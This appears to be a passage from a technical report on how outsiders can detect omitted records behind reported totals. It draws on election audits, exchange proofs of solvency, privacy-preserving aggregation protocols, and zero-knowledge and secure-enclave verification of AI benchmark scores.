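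The provider could instead track a random selection of the groups exactly, but that is much less efficient. To have a 99% chance of catching a single wrong group, it would have to track 99% of them.

An alarm from the synopsis doesn't show which group is wrong. The method also works only if the provider sees exactly the same stream as the company, since records that bypass the provider will be missing from both sides of the comparison. Schemes that fingerprint the traffic of an AI data centre have the same problem if any connection bypasses the observer.

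### Why a sample from the intermediary's own list is not enough

A verifier who can't watch every record might inspect a random few. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for countries that trade emission permits but want to keep their factories' data secret. Each firm publishes a commitment to its yearly emissions. The verifier can add up the commitments to check the national total without learning any single firm's figure. The country and the verifier then choose firms for on-site inspection by a joint random draw that neither can manipulate.

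The verifier randomly picks firms to inspect from a list that the country supplies, and Li and colleagues assume that this list is complete. Suppose a country has 100 firms and five of them report false figures. If the verifier inspects 20 at random, the chance of visiting at least one of the five is about 68%. If the country leaves those five off the list, the chance is zero, even if the verifier inspects all 95 firms on it. The inspectors would find only honest reports, and the total would match the commitments.

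A firm missing from the list can't be drawn, however large or fair the sample. The verifier therefore needs a list from another source or, failing that, a reliable figure for how many firms the list should contain.

### Missing ballots in election audits

Election auditors can work with such a figure. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine randomly drawn paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance they accept of confirming a wrong result. They draw the ballots using a *ballot manifest*, which lists the containers and the number of ballots in each. If the manifest omits a box, they cannot draw the ballots inside it.

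*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) shows how to audit an election when the manifest, the list of ballots, may be incomplete. The method needs an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, which might come from the signatures in the polling stations' registers. If the manifest lists fewer ballots than the limit, the auditors add imaginary ballots, or "phantoms", to make up the difference. Whenever they draw a phantom, or a listed ballot they can't find, they count it as the vote that would hurt the reported winner most.

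Suppose the reported result is 5,100 votes to 4,800, so the manifest lists 9,900 ballots, but 10,000 people signed the registers. The auditors add 100 phantom ballots to the manifest. A sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the auditors count each as a vote for the loser.

Bañuelos and Stark point out that the auditors don't also have to subtract the 100 missing ballots from the winner's lead, because the auditors are in effect sampling from an election in which every missing ballot went to the loser. The winner still leads that election by 5,100 to 4,900, so a large enough sample can confirm the result. If 400 ballots were missing, the loser would be ahead by 5,200 to 5,100, and the auditors should not expect to confirm the result. The same worst-case reasoning gave the developer's 1,000-task benchmark a floor of 72%, except that the auditors apply it only to the ballots they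 draw.

The upper limit has to be independent of whoever compiled the manifest and fairly close to the true number. If it is too low, the auditors again cannot sample some real ballots. A limit that is too high is safe but can make the audit useless. If the auditors know only that the district has 15,000 registered voters, they have to add 5,100 phantoms, and the audit can no longer confirm a lead of 300 votes.

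## Can contributors or planted test records reveal an omission?

Election auditors can often get an upper limit on the number of ballots from the polling station registers. Nobody outside a cryptocurrency exchange has a comparable figure for its customers' balances. But each customer knows that the total should include their own balance. If the exchange gives every customer a way to check this, together they can check that every balance is included, without any of them seeing the full list.

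### A tree of balances

The usual tool is a *Merkle sum tree*, which Gregory Maxwell proposed for Bitcoin exchanges in 2014. Suppose an exchange has four customers and owes Alice 6 coins, Bob 4, Carol 7 and Dan 5, for a total of 22.

The exchange first makes a "leaf" for each customer. Alice's leaf contains her balance and a hash $h_A$, computed from her balance, her customer ID and a random number that the exchange tells only her. The random number prevents anyone who sees the leaf from finding her ID by trying out IDs until the hash matches.

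The exchange then joins the leaves in pairs. The node above Alice and Bob contains the sum of their balances, 10, and the hash

$$h_{AB} = H(10,\; h_A,\; h_B),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The node above Carol and Dan contains the amount 12 and the hash $h_{CD} = H(12, h_C, h_D)$. Finally, the exchange joins these two nodes to make the root, which contains the total of 22 and the hash $H(22, h_{AB}, h_{CD})$. It publishes the root, which is a commitment to the whole tree.

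*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) explains that a customer needs only a small part of the tree to check that it includes her balance. The exchange sends Alice her random number, Bob's leaf and the node above Carol and Dan. She recomputes her leaf from her balance of 6. She adds Bob's 4 to get 10 and computes $h_{AB}$, then adds Carol and Dan's 12 to get 22 and computes the hash of the root. If her result matches the published root, her balance is in the tree. If the exchange had recorded her balance as zero, the hashes would not match. With a million customers, she would need about 20 nodes instead of two.

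The check reveals some private information. Alice learns that another customer has exactly 4 coins, but not who, and everyone learns the exchange's exact total. Dagher and colleagues report that some exchanges, including Kraken, gave such leaks as a reason to use a trusted auditor instead.

### How every customer could check and the total still be wrong

Maxwell's original design has a flaw that lets an exchange understate its debts even if every customer checks. The hash $h_{AB}$ depends on the sum of Alice's and Bob's balances but not on each balance separately. Alice can't recompute Bob's leaf, because she doesn't know his ID or his random number, so she has to accept whatever balance the exchange gives for him.

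Suppose the exchange writes 6 instead of 10 in the node above Alice and Bob. It tells Alice that her neighbour has 0 coins, and she calculates 6 + 0 = 6. It tells Bob that his neighbour has 2 coins, and he calculates 4 + 2 = 6. Both then compute the same hash, $H(6, h_A, h_B)$, and both are satisfied. (A balance of zero might look suspicious, but the exchange could claim 8 coins instead, by telling Alice that her neighbour has 2 and Bob that his has 4.)

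The exchange can use the same trick to write 7 in the node above Carol and Dan, and 7 again in the root. All four customers' checks still succeed, so the exchange appears to owe 7 coins when it owes 22. In general, it can reduce the reported total to the size of its largest single balance.

qpzm, in *Security Analysis of Summa Proof of Solvency*, traces the flaw to Alice's inability to recompute her neighbour's hash. She and Bob could discover the lie by comparing what the exchange told them, but customers don't normally know who their neighbours in the tree are.

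The repair is to put both balances into the hash separately:

$$h_{AB} = H(6,\; 4,\; h_A,\; h_B).$$

If the exchange now tells Alice that Bob has 0 coins, she computes a hash from 6 and 0, while Bob computes one from 2 and 4. The hashes differ, so at least one does not lead to the published root. Chalkias and colleagues adopt this repair and credit it to a 2019 paper by Hu, Zhang and Guo and to an earlier scheme called ZeroLedge.

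A sound design can still fail if it is implemented incorrectly. Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022), in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, found that several prominent exchanges had made such mistakes in their proofs. Some used weak hash functions or shortened the hashes to 8 bytes, and some put the wrong inputs into the tree. Others did not guarantee that every customer's ID was unique. If two customers have the same ID and the same balance, an exchange can show both of them the same leaf and count the balance only once.

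### What later designs added

Provisions, the system of Dagher and colleagues, hides both the balances and the total. The exchange publishes a commitment to each balance, of a kind that anyone can combine. If Alice's commitment is $g^6 h^{r_1}$ and Bob's is $g^4 h^{r_2}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and the $r$'s are random, their product is

$$g^6 h^{r_1} \times g^4 h^{r_2} = g^{10} h^{r_1 + r_2},$$

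which is a commitment to 10. Anyone can therefore compute a commitment to the exchange's total debts without learning a single balance. The exchange also gives a zero-knowledge proof that no balance is negative, which rules out the fictitious account with minus one million coins. The price is a large publication, of up to 20 gigabytes for an exchange with millions of customers.

DAPOL+, a design from 2021, puts similar commitments into a tree, so the exchange only has to publish the root. It also hides the number of customers. An earlier version, DAPOL, tried to hide it with dummy accounts, but Falzon, El Khiyaoui and colleagues say its method is flawed and that fixing it requires longer proofs for each customer.

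In DAPOL+, an auditor must go through every customer's proof to check the sum. Binance avoids this by publishing a short zero-knowledge proof that the balances in an ordinary hash tree add up to the stated total. Creating such proofs takes a lot of computing, so Binance divides its customers into batches of several hundred. According to Mohamed and Karame, a 32-core machine reportedly needs about a minute for 700 customers. *Notus* (Xin, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of Binance customers at 45 million, which would take one machine more than six weeks at that rate.

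Xin and colleagues designed Notus to detect changes an exchange makes between a customer's checks. Suppose a customer with 1,000 coins checks in January and again in July. The exchange can reduce her recorded balance to 1 coin in February, publish a lower total, and restore the 1,000 coins in June. Both of her checks succeed. Notus links each customer's record to a hash chain of their past transactions and requires the exchange to prove that each new version of the books correctly extends these chains. A single check in July will then reveal the February change, although the exchange may already have benefited from the false total.

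All four designs make it harder to falsify the arithmetic or to learn other people's balances. None can show that a customer's balance is missing unless that customer checks. Dagher and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable if nobody else may know the balance.

### The chance that somebody notices

Most customers will never check, so it matters how many have to. Suppose each customer checks with probability $c$, independently of the others, and the exchange omits $m$ customers. One omitted customer fails to check with probability $1 - c$, and all of them fail to check with probability $(1-c)^m$. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

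$$P = 1 - (1-c)^m.$$

The total number of customers doesn't appear in this formula. Chalkias and colleagues also prove that in a repaired tree the exchange can't improve its chances with subtler methods, such as false subtotals or negative balances. For each such method, the exchange could instead set some balances to zero and state a total at least as low, with the same risk of detection.

| Share of customers who check | 10 omitted | 100 omitted | 10,000 omitted |
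|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Mohamed and Karame note that earlier work considered it enough for 0.05% of customers, or one in 2,000, to check. That is true if the exchange has to omit thousands of customers to hide its losses. But the chance of detection depends on how many customers are omitted, regardless of how much they hold. An exchange with a few very rich customers might need to omit only ten, which would have a 0.5% chance of being detected.

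There is little evidence about how many customers check. *LPOR* compares its readable public ledger with an ordinary hash tree, for an exchange that omits 100 of its ten million customers. The estimated chance of detection is 1–10% for the tree and 39–99% for the ledger. The whole difference comes from assuming that 0.01–0.1% of customers check the tree and 0.5–5% check the ledger. It's plausible that an easier check attracts more people, but no experiment supports either range.

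Elections provide at least one measured checking rate. Estonians who vote online can verify their vote with an app, and nearly 10% of them did so in the 2024 European Parliament election, a record, according to *I-voting* by Estonia's Information System Authority. If 10% of voters check, anyone who interferes with 29 randomly chosen votes has about a 95% chance of being noticed. A checking rate far above 0.05% is therefore possible, but it would be rash to expect the same from an exchange's customers, because Estonia had nearly twenty years' experience of online voting by then.

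### Customers who are easy to predict

The formula also assumes that the exchange can't tell who will check. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) explains why it often can. Customers usually begin the check on the exchange's own website, so the exchange can record who asks for a proof and then omit customers who have never asked.

Jump Crypto, a cryptocurrency firm, calculated how many more customers an exchange can omit if it can predict who knows how to check. In its example, 5% of customers know how, and each of them has a 20% chance of checking, so a randomly chosen customer has a 1% chance of checking. An exchange that omits customers at random can omit only 10 and keep a 90% chance of escaping detection. If it can avoid 99% of the customers who know how to check, the chance that an omitted customer checks falls to 0.01%, and it can omit 1,054 at the same risk.

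A single complaint may also have no effect. Customers forget about recent trades and wrongly think that their balance is missing, so an exchange can dismiss a few genuine complaints as mistakes. If it takes 50 complaints before anybody acts, the same exchange can omit more than 400,000 customers. Jump Crypto doesn't claim that these numbers are realistic, but they show how much the result depends on customers checking their balances and on others taking their complaints seriously.

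Some of these problems can be fixed. An exchange that takes a day to answer each request could use the time to put that customer back into the tree and drop someone else. Publishing the root before anyone asks for a proof prevents this, because the exchange can't change the tree afterwards. To stop the exchange from learning who checks, Chalkias and colleagues suggest *private information retrieval*, a technique for fetching one item from a database without revealing which. The exchange could also send every customer a proof automatically, though Jump Crypto expects this to produce more false alarms.

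Complaints also need evidence. If a customer says she had 100 coins and the exchange says she had 50, an outsider can't tell who is right without a record of the transactions. Chalkias and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides sign each transaction.

Prediction is much less of a problem with accidental omissions, because a computer fault omits records regardless of who is likely to complain. England's missing Covid-19 files contained 15,841 cases. Patients had no way to look up whether the daily total included their case, but if one in 2,000 had done so, there would have been a better than 99.9% chance that at least one of the missing patients noticed.

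### Customers who agree not to check

Jump Crypto expects large institutions to check constantly, so a dishonest exchange would normally avoid omitting them. Mohamed and Karame point out that the exchange could instead make a deal with these institutions.

Suppose an exchange has 900 coins but owes its customers 1,000, including 100 to a customer named Erin. Shortly before the next proof, the exchange offers her something in return for not checking, such as the right to withdraw her money before everyone else. It then records her balance as zero and publishes a total of 900. Every other customer's check succeeds, and the exchange looks solvent.

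The formula doesn't help here, because the only omitted customer has a checking probability of zero. Daily checks by all the other customers would make no difference.

Erin also takes very little risk. If she begins to doubt that the exchange will pay her, she can run the check and complain that it cheated her. Nobody can prove that she agreed to the omission, because she can say she forgot to check earlier. Mohamed and Karame conclude that a rational customer would always accept such an offer. That seems too strong, since an exchange in this position may collapse before she can withdraw anything, but she would face some of that risk even if she refused.

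Earlier designs deliberately left this case out. Their definitions of security protected only honest customers, so the total didn't have to include a debt to a dishonest one. That is reasonable for protecting each customer's own claim, but not for finding out whether the exchange can pay everybody, because the exchange still owes Erin her 100 coins.

### Making customers sign every change

In Mohamed and Karame's remedy, each customer has a signing key, and the exchange may change a balance only if the customer has signed the change. At the end of each period, the exchange publishes new commitments to the balances and the customers' public keys. It also publishes a proof that customers signed all the changes and that it has not removed or replaced any keys. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the balances.

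The exchange now needs Erin's signature on a withdrawal to reduce her recorded balance from 100 coins to zero. She can still collude by signing, but she could not claim later that the exchange acted without her consent, so she would have to trust an exchange that she knows is short of money.

The other customers also have less to do. Those who make no transactions don't need to check anything, because the auditors would notice an unsigned change to their balances. A new customer still has to confirm once that the exchange has registered the right key. Anyone who requests a change has to confirm afterwards that the exchange made it, because the exchange can ignore a request.

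This seems to leave a way around the remedy. If Erin deposits another 100 coins and never asks the exchange to record them, the auditors will find no unsigned change. She could later claim that the exchange ignored her request, much as she could previously claim she forgot to check. Closing this gap would require an independent record of deposits.

In tests with 65,536 customers, the prototype handled 369 balance changes a second, while the fastest earlier design in the comparison handled 145 and Notus handled fewer than four. A big exchange can face about a million changes in three minutes, or more than 5,000 a second. Mohamed and Karame propose dividing the customers among many machines, and estimate that 4,096 machines could serve about 268 million people. Each customer can sign only one change per period, so an active trader would have to combine many trades into one signature.

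Managing cryptographic keys may be the harder requirement. Dagher and colleagues designed Provisions on the assumption that an exchange's customers are unwilling or unable to do this. If the exchange held the keys for them, it could sign the changes itself, so a signature would not prove that the customer had approved the change.

### Planted test records

Many totals have no contributors who are able and willing to check them. A verifier can then become a contributor by secretly inserting a *planted test record* to see whether the intermediary counts it.

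Jump Crypto suggests a version of this for exchanges, where auditors open accounts while posing as ordinary customers. The auditors always check, are less likely than ordinary customers to misread the result, and can start an investigation after one or two failures. The exchange also doesn't know to bribe them, because it doesn't know they are auditors.

The same method works for a company that keeps its database with an outside provider. The company mixes invented records with the real ones before handing them over. When it later asks for, say, all orders above €1,000, it knows which invented orders the answer should include. If one is missing, the provider has left something out.

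A total is harder to test than a list because the verifier can't see which records went into it. The verifier can ask for an inclusion proof for its test records, as any other contributor could, or place them where it already knows the correct total. For instance, a health ministry could submit 300 fictitious cases from a district that doesn't exist and check whether the reported total for that district is 300. This would reveal accidental losses, but an intermediary that wanted to cheat might notice the district and take special care to count its cases correctly. The verifier also has to subtract the test records from the final total.

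The chance of detection follows from the same reasoning as before. If the intermediary omits a share $f$ of all records at random, each of $n$ test records survives with probability $1 - f$, so the chance that at least one goes missing is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With 300 test records and a random omission of 1%, this is about 95%. With 30 test records it is only 26%.

Small omissions are hard to catch this way. If an exchange with ten million customers omits 100 at random, 1,000 undercover accounts have only about a 1% chance of including one of them. If it omits only customers who have agreed to stay silent, no undercover account will be among those omitted.

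### Why batches change the calculation

The 95% figure assumes that the intermediary omits each record independently. If it omits whole batches, the test records in a batch are either all included or all missing.

The developer's benchmark from earlier has 1,000 tasks in 20 batches. Suppose a verifier plants 300 test records, all in the same 10 batches. If the developer drops one batch at random, there is a 50% chance that it is one of those 10. Otherwise, all 300 records are counted and the verifier notices nothing. Adding another 300 test records to the same 10 batches would not raise the chance of detection.

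If the developer drops two batches, the verifier misses the omission only when both come from the 10 that contain no test records. The chance of that is

$$\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{19} \approx 24\%,$$

so the chance of detection rises to 76%. With one test record in each of the 20 batches, however, the verifier is certain to detect the loss of any batch. Twenty well-placed records are therefore better than 300 badly placed ones.

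A verifier often can't choose which batch a test record goes into, because the intermediary groups the records after they arrive. Random allocation is a reasonable substitute. If each test record is equally likely to end up in any of the 20 batches, 59 test records give a 95% chance that at least one is in the omitted batch.

Test records can mislead if they aren't allocated to batches at random. A verifier who can submit records through only a few clinics or on only a few days will test only the batches that those clinics or days produce. The files that went missing in England were the ones that had grown too large. Test records in smaller files would have arrived safely and given false reassurance about the rest.

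Even planting a test record in every batch may not reveal that the developer has removed individual records. If the developer deletes five tasks at random from a batch of 50 that includes one test record, the test record has a 10% chance of being deleted. If the developer deletes only failed tasks, a test record that looks like a pass will never be deleted. One that looks like a failure has a 50% chance of being deleted if the batch has ten failures, including the test record, and the developer deletes five of them at random.

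### Receipts that limit overstatement

Test records and customers' checks can reveal missing records, but they cannot reveal that a clinic has invented patients to get more public money. An invented patient has no real person behind it to check the record and complain, and the clinic has an incentive to count any planted patient as well.

Kaklamanis, Wang and colleagues designed *Verifiable Aggregate Receipts* for this situation. The party that pays for a service issues one digital receipt to each eligible person, who hands it to the provider when they receive the service. The provider later proves to the payer how many receipts it has collected, without revealing which people they came from.

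They built a working version for Bluesky, a social network where services called "feed generators" select posts for their subscribers. A creator might pay a feed generator to promote a post. The creator makes a receipt for every registered user and encrypts it so that only that user can open it. When a user views the post, their app decrypts the receipt and returns it to the feed generator. At the audit, the feed generator must commit to the receipts it holds before the creator reveals a random value that the proof must use, so it can't adapt its records to fit that value.

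The system has two versions. One uses *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces so that only someone with enough of them can reconstruct it. If each receipt is a piece, and reconstructing the secret takes about 500,000 of them, a provider that produces the secret must have served roughly that many people. This version can show only that the count has reached an approximate threshold. The other version uses a different kind of cryptography to prove an exact count. For a million users, the provider needs about 34 seconds to create a proof with secret sharing and 9.7 seconds with the exact version. Issuing the receipts takes less than two seconds in both.

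The guarantee covers only overstatement. A provider does not have to use all its receipts, so one with 600,000 can set 100,000 aside and prove that it has 500,000. A clinic paid per patient would lose money by doing this, but a streaming service that owes musicians a fee for each play would save money. Receipts alone would therefore not protect the musicians.

The proof also counts receipts, which may not match the services delivered. A feed generator could register thousands of fake users and return their receipts without showing the post to anybody. The payer therefore needs a trustworthy list of eligible people, again from outside the intermediary, before issuing anything.

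### Shareholder votes

Votes at company meetings can also disappear in batches, because most investors hold their shares through intermediaries. A pension fund may hold its shares through a bank, which holds them through a larger custodian, which holds them through a central depository. Voting instructions pass along such a chain to the company, and a custodian may combine many clients' votes into one figure. If a custodian's submission arrives late or the company rejects it, all the votes in it are lost, even if the company adds up the remaining votes correctly.

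The EU's Shareholder Rights Directive entitles shareholders to ask for confirmation that the company has recorded and counted their votes. The investor's bank can confirm that it received the instruction and passed it on, but it may not know what happened after that. The company knows what it counted, but it may have received only a combined figure of, say, two million votes in favour. In that case, it can confirm that the result includes the two million votes but can't tell whether the pension fund's 5,000 are among them.

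The bank therefore has to show that its figure includes the fund's votes, the custodian that its figure includes the bank's, and the company that the result includes the custodian's. This is the structure of a Merkle sum tree, with each custodian as a node, and an investor could check a path through it as Alice did.

Such checks would be good at detecting the loss of a large batch. If a custodian's submission containing the votes of 2,000 investors went missing, and each investor independently had a 1% chance of checking, about 20 would discover that their votes were missing. Planted votes would detect the same loss only if at least one had passed through that custodian.

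## What do cryptographic proofs and secure hardware prove about a total?

Customers' checks and planted test records cover only some of the records behind a total, so they usually miss a small omission. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can make it practically impossible to report a wrong sum for a given set of records. Whether they also reveal a missing batch depends on who decides which records are in the set.

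### Splitting a sum between two servers

One way to rely less on an intermediary is to divide its job between organisations that are unlikely to conspire. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes such a system for companies that want statistics from phones or cars without collecting each user's data. The system uses a simple form of secret sharing, in which the pieces of a secret add up to the secret.

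Suppose three clinics have 3, 5 and 4 patients with a rare disease, and a health ministry needs only the total. All sums are replaced by their remainder after dividing by 101, so every number stays between 0 and 100. Each clinic sends server A a random number in that range and sends server B the number that, added to the first, gives its true count.

| | True count | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
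| Clinic 1 | 3 | 70 | 34 |
| Clinic 2 | 5 | 40 | 66 |
| Clinic 3 | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Sum (remainder) | 12 | 64 | 49 |

Server A learns nothing about clinic 1 from the number 70, because any true count would match it with some number for B. Each server publishes only its own sum. The ministry adds 64 and 49 to get 113, which leaves a remainder of 12. (Real systems use a much larger prime than 101, so that the total can't exceed it.)

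A faulty or dishonest clinic could ruin the total by reporting 90 patients, and neither server would detect it, because each receives only a random-looking number. In Prio, each client therefore sends a proof that its value is in an allowed range, and the proof is split into shares like the data. In a test with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. The proof shows only that the value is in range, so a clinic with 5 patients can still report 6.

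Prio keeps the data private as long as at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if they all are. Whoever runs server A can hide five patients by publishing 59 instead of 64, which makes the total 7, without knowing any clinic's count.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered protecting the total against dishonest servers but doubted that it was worthwhile. If a system with $s$ servers still gives the right total when $k$ of them are faulty, it can protect privacy against at most $s - k - 1$ dishonest servers working together. With two servers and one faulty, this limit is zero. In the example, if the total had to survive the loss of server A, server B would need enough information to work out the total alone.

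### Matching counts and checksums

The Internet Engineering Task Force is preparing a standard for this kind of system. The current draft is *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026). The protocol (DAP) uses exactly two servers, a "Leader" that coordinates the work and a "Helper" that assists it. A third party, the "Collector", receives a share of the result from each server and adds the two shares together.

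The servers have to add up the same reports. If server A in the example loses clinic 2's report but server B keeps it, their sums are 24 and 49, and the ministry gets a total of 73 patients. DAP guards against this by giving each report a random ID. For each batch, each server keeps a count of the reports and a checksum, which it makes by hashing every ID and combining the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order. When the Leader asks for the Helper's share of a result, it sends its count and checksum, and the Helper must refuse if either differs from its own.

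The Leader also sends the Collector a count of the reports with the result. This would be useful to a Collector that knows how many reports to expect, but the Helper's encrypted share doesn't contain a count, so a dishonest Leader could apparently give the Helper the true count, say 900, and tell the Collector 1,000. A careful Collector would also ask the Helper for its count.

### Reports the Helper never receives

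Even when the counts and checksums match, the Leader may have dropped reports. In the original Prio, a client sends one share directly to each server. In DAP, as Geoghegan and colleagues explain, both shares go through the Leader, with the Helper's share encrypted so that the Leader can't read or change it. The Helper receives only the reports that the Leader forwards.

If the Leader discards clinic 2's report, the Helper has no record of it. The Leader's sum is 24 and the Helper's is 84. These add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7, the correct total for clinics 1 and 3. Both servers have counted two reports, and their checksums agree.

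*Bulk Report Submission for Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP)* (Thomson and Koshelev, 2024) points out that a Leader can already remove selected reports without the Helper's knowledge. The Leader can't read the values, but it can see when a client created each report and often the internet address that sent it, so it could drop every report from one region or one day. Thomson and Koshelev proposed adding a public information field to reports and warned that the field could let a Leader select reports more precisely. DAP has since added such a field.

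Geoghegan and colleagues list the omission of reports by a server among the attacks that DAP does not defend against. In the drafts, "verifiable" has a narrower meaning, which IETF (2026) defines in a companion draft as the ability to detect and remove invalid measurements from clients.

Some reports also go missing when everyone is honest. DAP doesn't require clients to retry a failed upload. Once the servers have released the total for a batch, they must reject any late reports for that batch, because otherwise anyone could compare the old and new totals to find a late value. A Collector therefore can't treat every small shortfall as evidence of cheating.

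To detect dropped reports, someone other than the Leader has to know which ones to expect. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that the servers could keep a list of registered clients, such as the students at a university, and publish nothing until enough of them have sent signed reports. This is meant to stop an attacker from blocking every student but one and reading that student's value from the total, but the list would also provide an expected count. In DAP, clients could also send their report IDs directly to the Helper, which could then ask about any that the Leader hadn't forwarded. That would add to the Helper's work, which the designers have tried to keep light.

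### Turning a benchmark score into a provable statement

Dividing the records between two servers does little for a benchmark score, because the developer produces all the records itself. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer can instead prove that a model with secret weights achieved a given score. (A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine its answers. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.)

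The developer first rewrites the model as a *circuit*, a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It uses the circuit to generate one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then runs the model normally on the test questions and records the answers. For each answer, it proves that the circuit, using weights with a particular hash, produces that answer to the question. Finally, it combines the proofs into evidence for the score.

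Let $f(x, W)$ be the answer that a model with weights $W$ gives to question $x$. If there are $N$ questions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the statement is that the developer knows weights $W$ for which

$$H(W) = h \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(x_i, W) = y_i}{N} = p.$$

The hash $h$, the questions, the correct answers and the score $p$ are public, but the weights stay secret. The hash is a commitment to the weights.

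The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them all, so that anyone can check each one and work out the score. For a small model that reads handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set and the key for checking them take up less than 100 megabytes. But publishing the proofs reveals the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The developer can avoid this by making one more proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers give the stated score.

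The proof would catch some omissions. If the tasks are public and the developer has dropped 100 of the 1,000, the statement has to list the remaining tasks, and anyone can see that there are only 900. If the tasks are secret, the statement might contain only a hash of the test set, which doesn't show its size. The verifier then needs the hash of the full set from whoever wrote the benchmark.

The same condition applies to "verifiable testing", which *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines as certifying that a metric comes from the declared test data and the committed model under a specified procedure. Someone still has to check that the declared data are the right data.

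A valid proof also doesn't show that the developer's customers are using the same model. South and colleagues suggest that a customer who doubts an answer could challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the published hash. Under this approach, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", the developer can give the answer immediately and produce the proof later. Each proof covers only the challenged answer, but challenging answers at random gives some assurance about the rest.

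### The cost of proofs for language models

Checking a proof takes little computing, but making one takes far more than running the model. Proofs for language models take especially large amounts of computing because the models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and South and colleagues' method needs a proof for each token. If a model writes 500 tokens for each of 1,000 tasks, the developer has to make 500,000 proofs. The developer can make them in parallel because it already has the full text, but this doesn't reduce the total work.

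The grading needs a proof too. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, where the program only compares two letters, but harder for a coding benchmark such as HumanEval, where the grader must run the code the model wrote. South and colleagues demonstrated their method for language models on a sample of HumanEval, using a small model designed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

Later work has made proofs faster, but they remain impractical for large models. Peng and colleagues reviewed research published up to August 2025 and still counted the heavy computation needed for proving among the main obstacles. They rate the extra running time as moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs and low for secure enclaves. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci judged proofs to be computationally prohibitive for models with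 tens of billions of parameters (weights). The time and memory needed per token depend heavily on the model's design, the length of the text and how the circuit represents numbers.

A verifier could reduce the proving work by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would first commit to all 1,000 answers, and the verifier would then choose 59 at random, which would cut the work to about one-seventeenth. If 5% of the answers were false, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. Like any sample from the intermediary's own list, it would not reveal tasks that the developer had left off the list.

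### Running the benchmark in a secure enclave

A secure enclave avoids most of this extra computation, because the processor runs the model normally and then signs a statement about what it ran. This is called *hardware attestation*. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use it for AI benchmarks when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its test questions.

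The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test questions and on the audit program, which runs the test and calculates the score. The audit then has four steps.

1. The enclave starts from a publicly available software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing a hash of the image and the enclave's public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the chip maker's signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expect. If both are right, the developer encrypts its model for this enclave, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the audit program.
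3. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and runs the audit. The program produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a second statement, which links these hashes to the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

A customer can later connect to a new enclave that runs the same model. The enclave compares the model's hash with the published one and stops if they differ. With each answer, the customer receives a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the question and the answer. If the answer shows that the audit missed a problem, the customer can give the regulator this statement as evidence.

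Together, the signed statements show that a particular program, run on a particular model and set of questions, produced a particular result. They don't show that the program or questions were any good. Bicakci makes the same distinction about a system that would help public agencies evaluate grant proposals. Attestation would show which model and scoring rules the agency used, but not whether the decision was sound.

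### What the prototype did and cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta. The enclaves have limited memory and run on CPUs, without the GPUs that normally run such models, so the team used a compressed version of the model that stores each weight in 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations, and compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups.

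| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Based on the prices in the paper's table, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Most of the extra cost comes from using CPUs. The enclave made the model about 10% slower on the same number of cores, but it also needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price.

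The general knowledge score also shows why the audit program matters. The score is 51.4% if the program counts unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4% if it leaves them out, so about 52 of the 500 answers must have been unreadable. Leaving out about a tenth of the records raises the score by six points, much as in the example of the two missing batches. An attestation would be equally valid for either score. The program's hash fixes which rule applied, but someone has to read the program to find out what the rule is. If the auditor keeps the program secret, the public depends on the regulator to read it.

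The score is also for the compressed model, which did 7.5 points worse than the 16-bit version on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues include an optional step in which an enclave compresses the original model and signs a statement linking the two models' hashes. This proves that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike, so a customer using the full model still has to work out how well the score applies to it.

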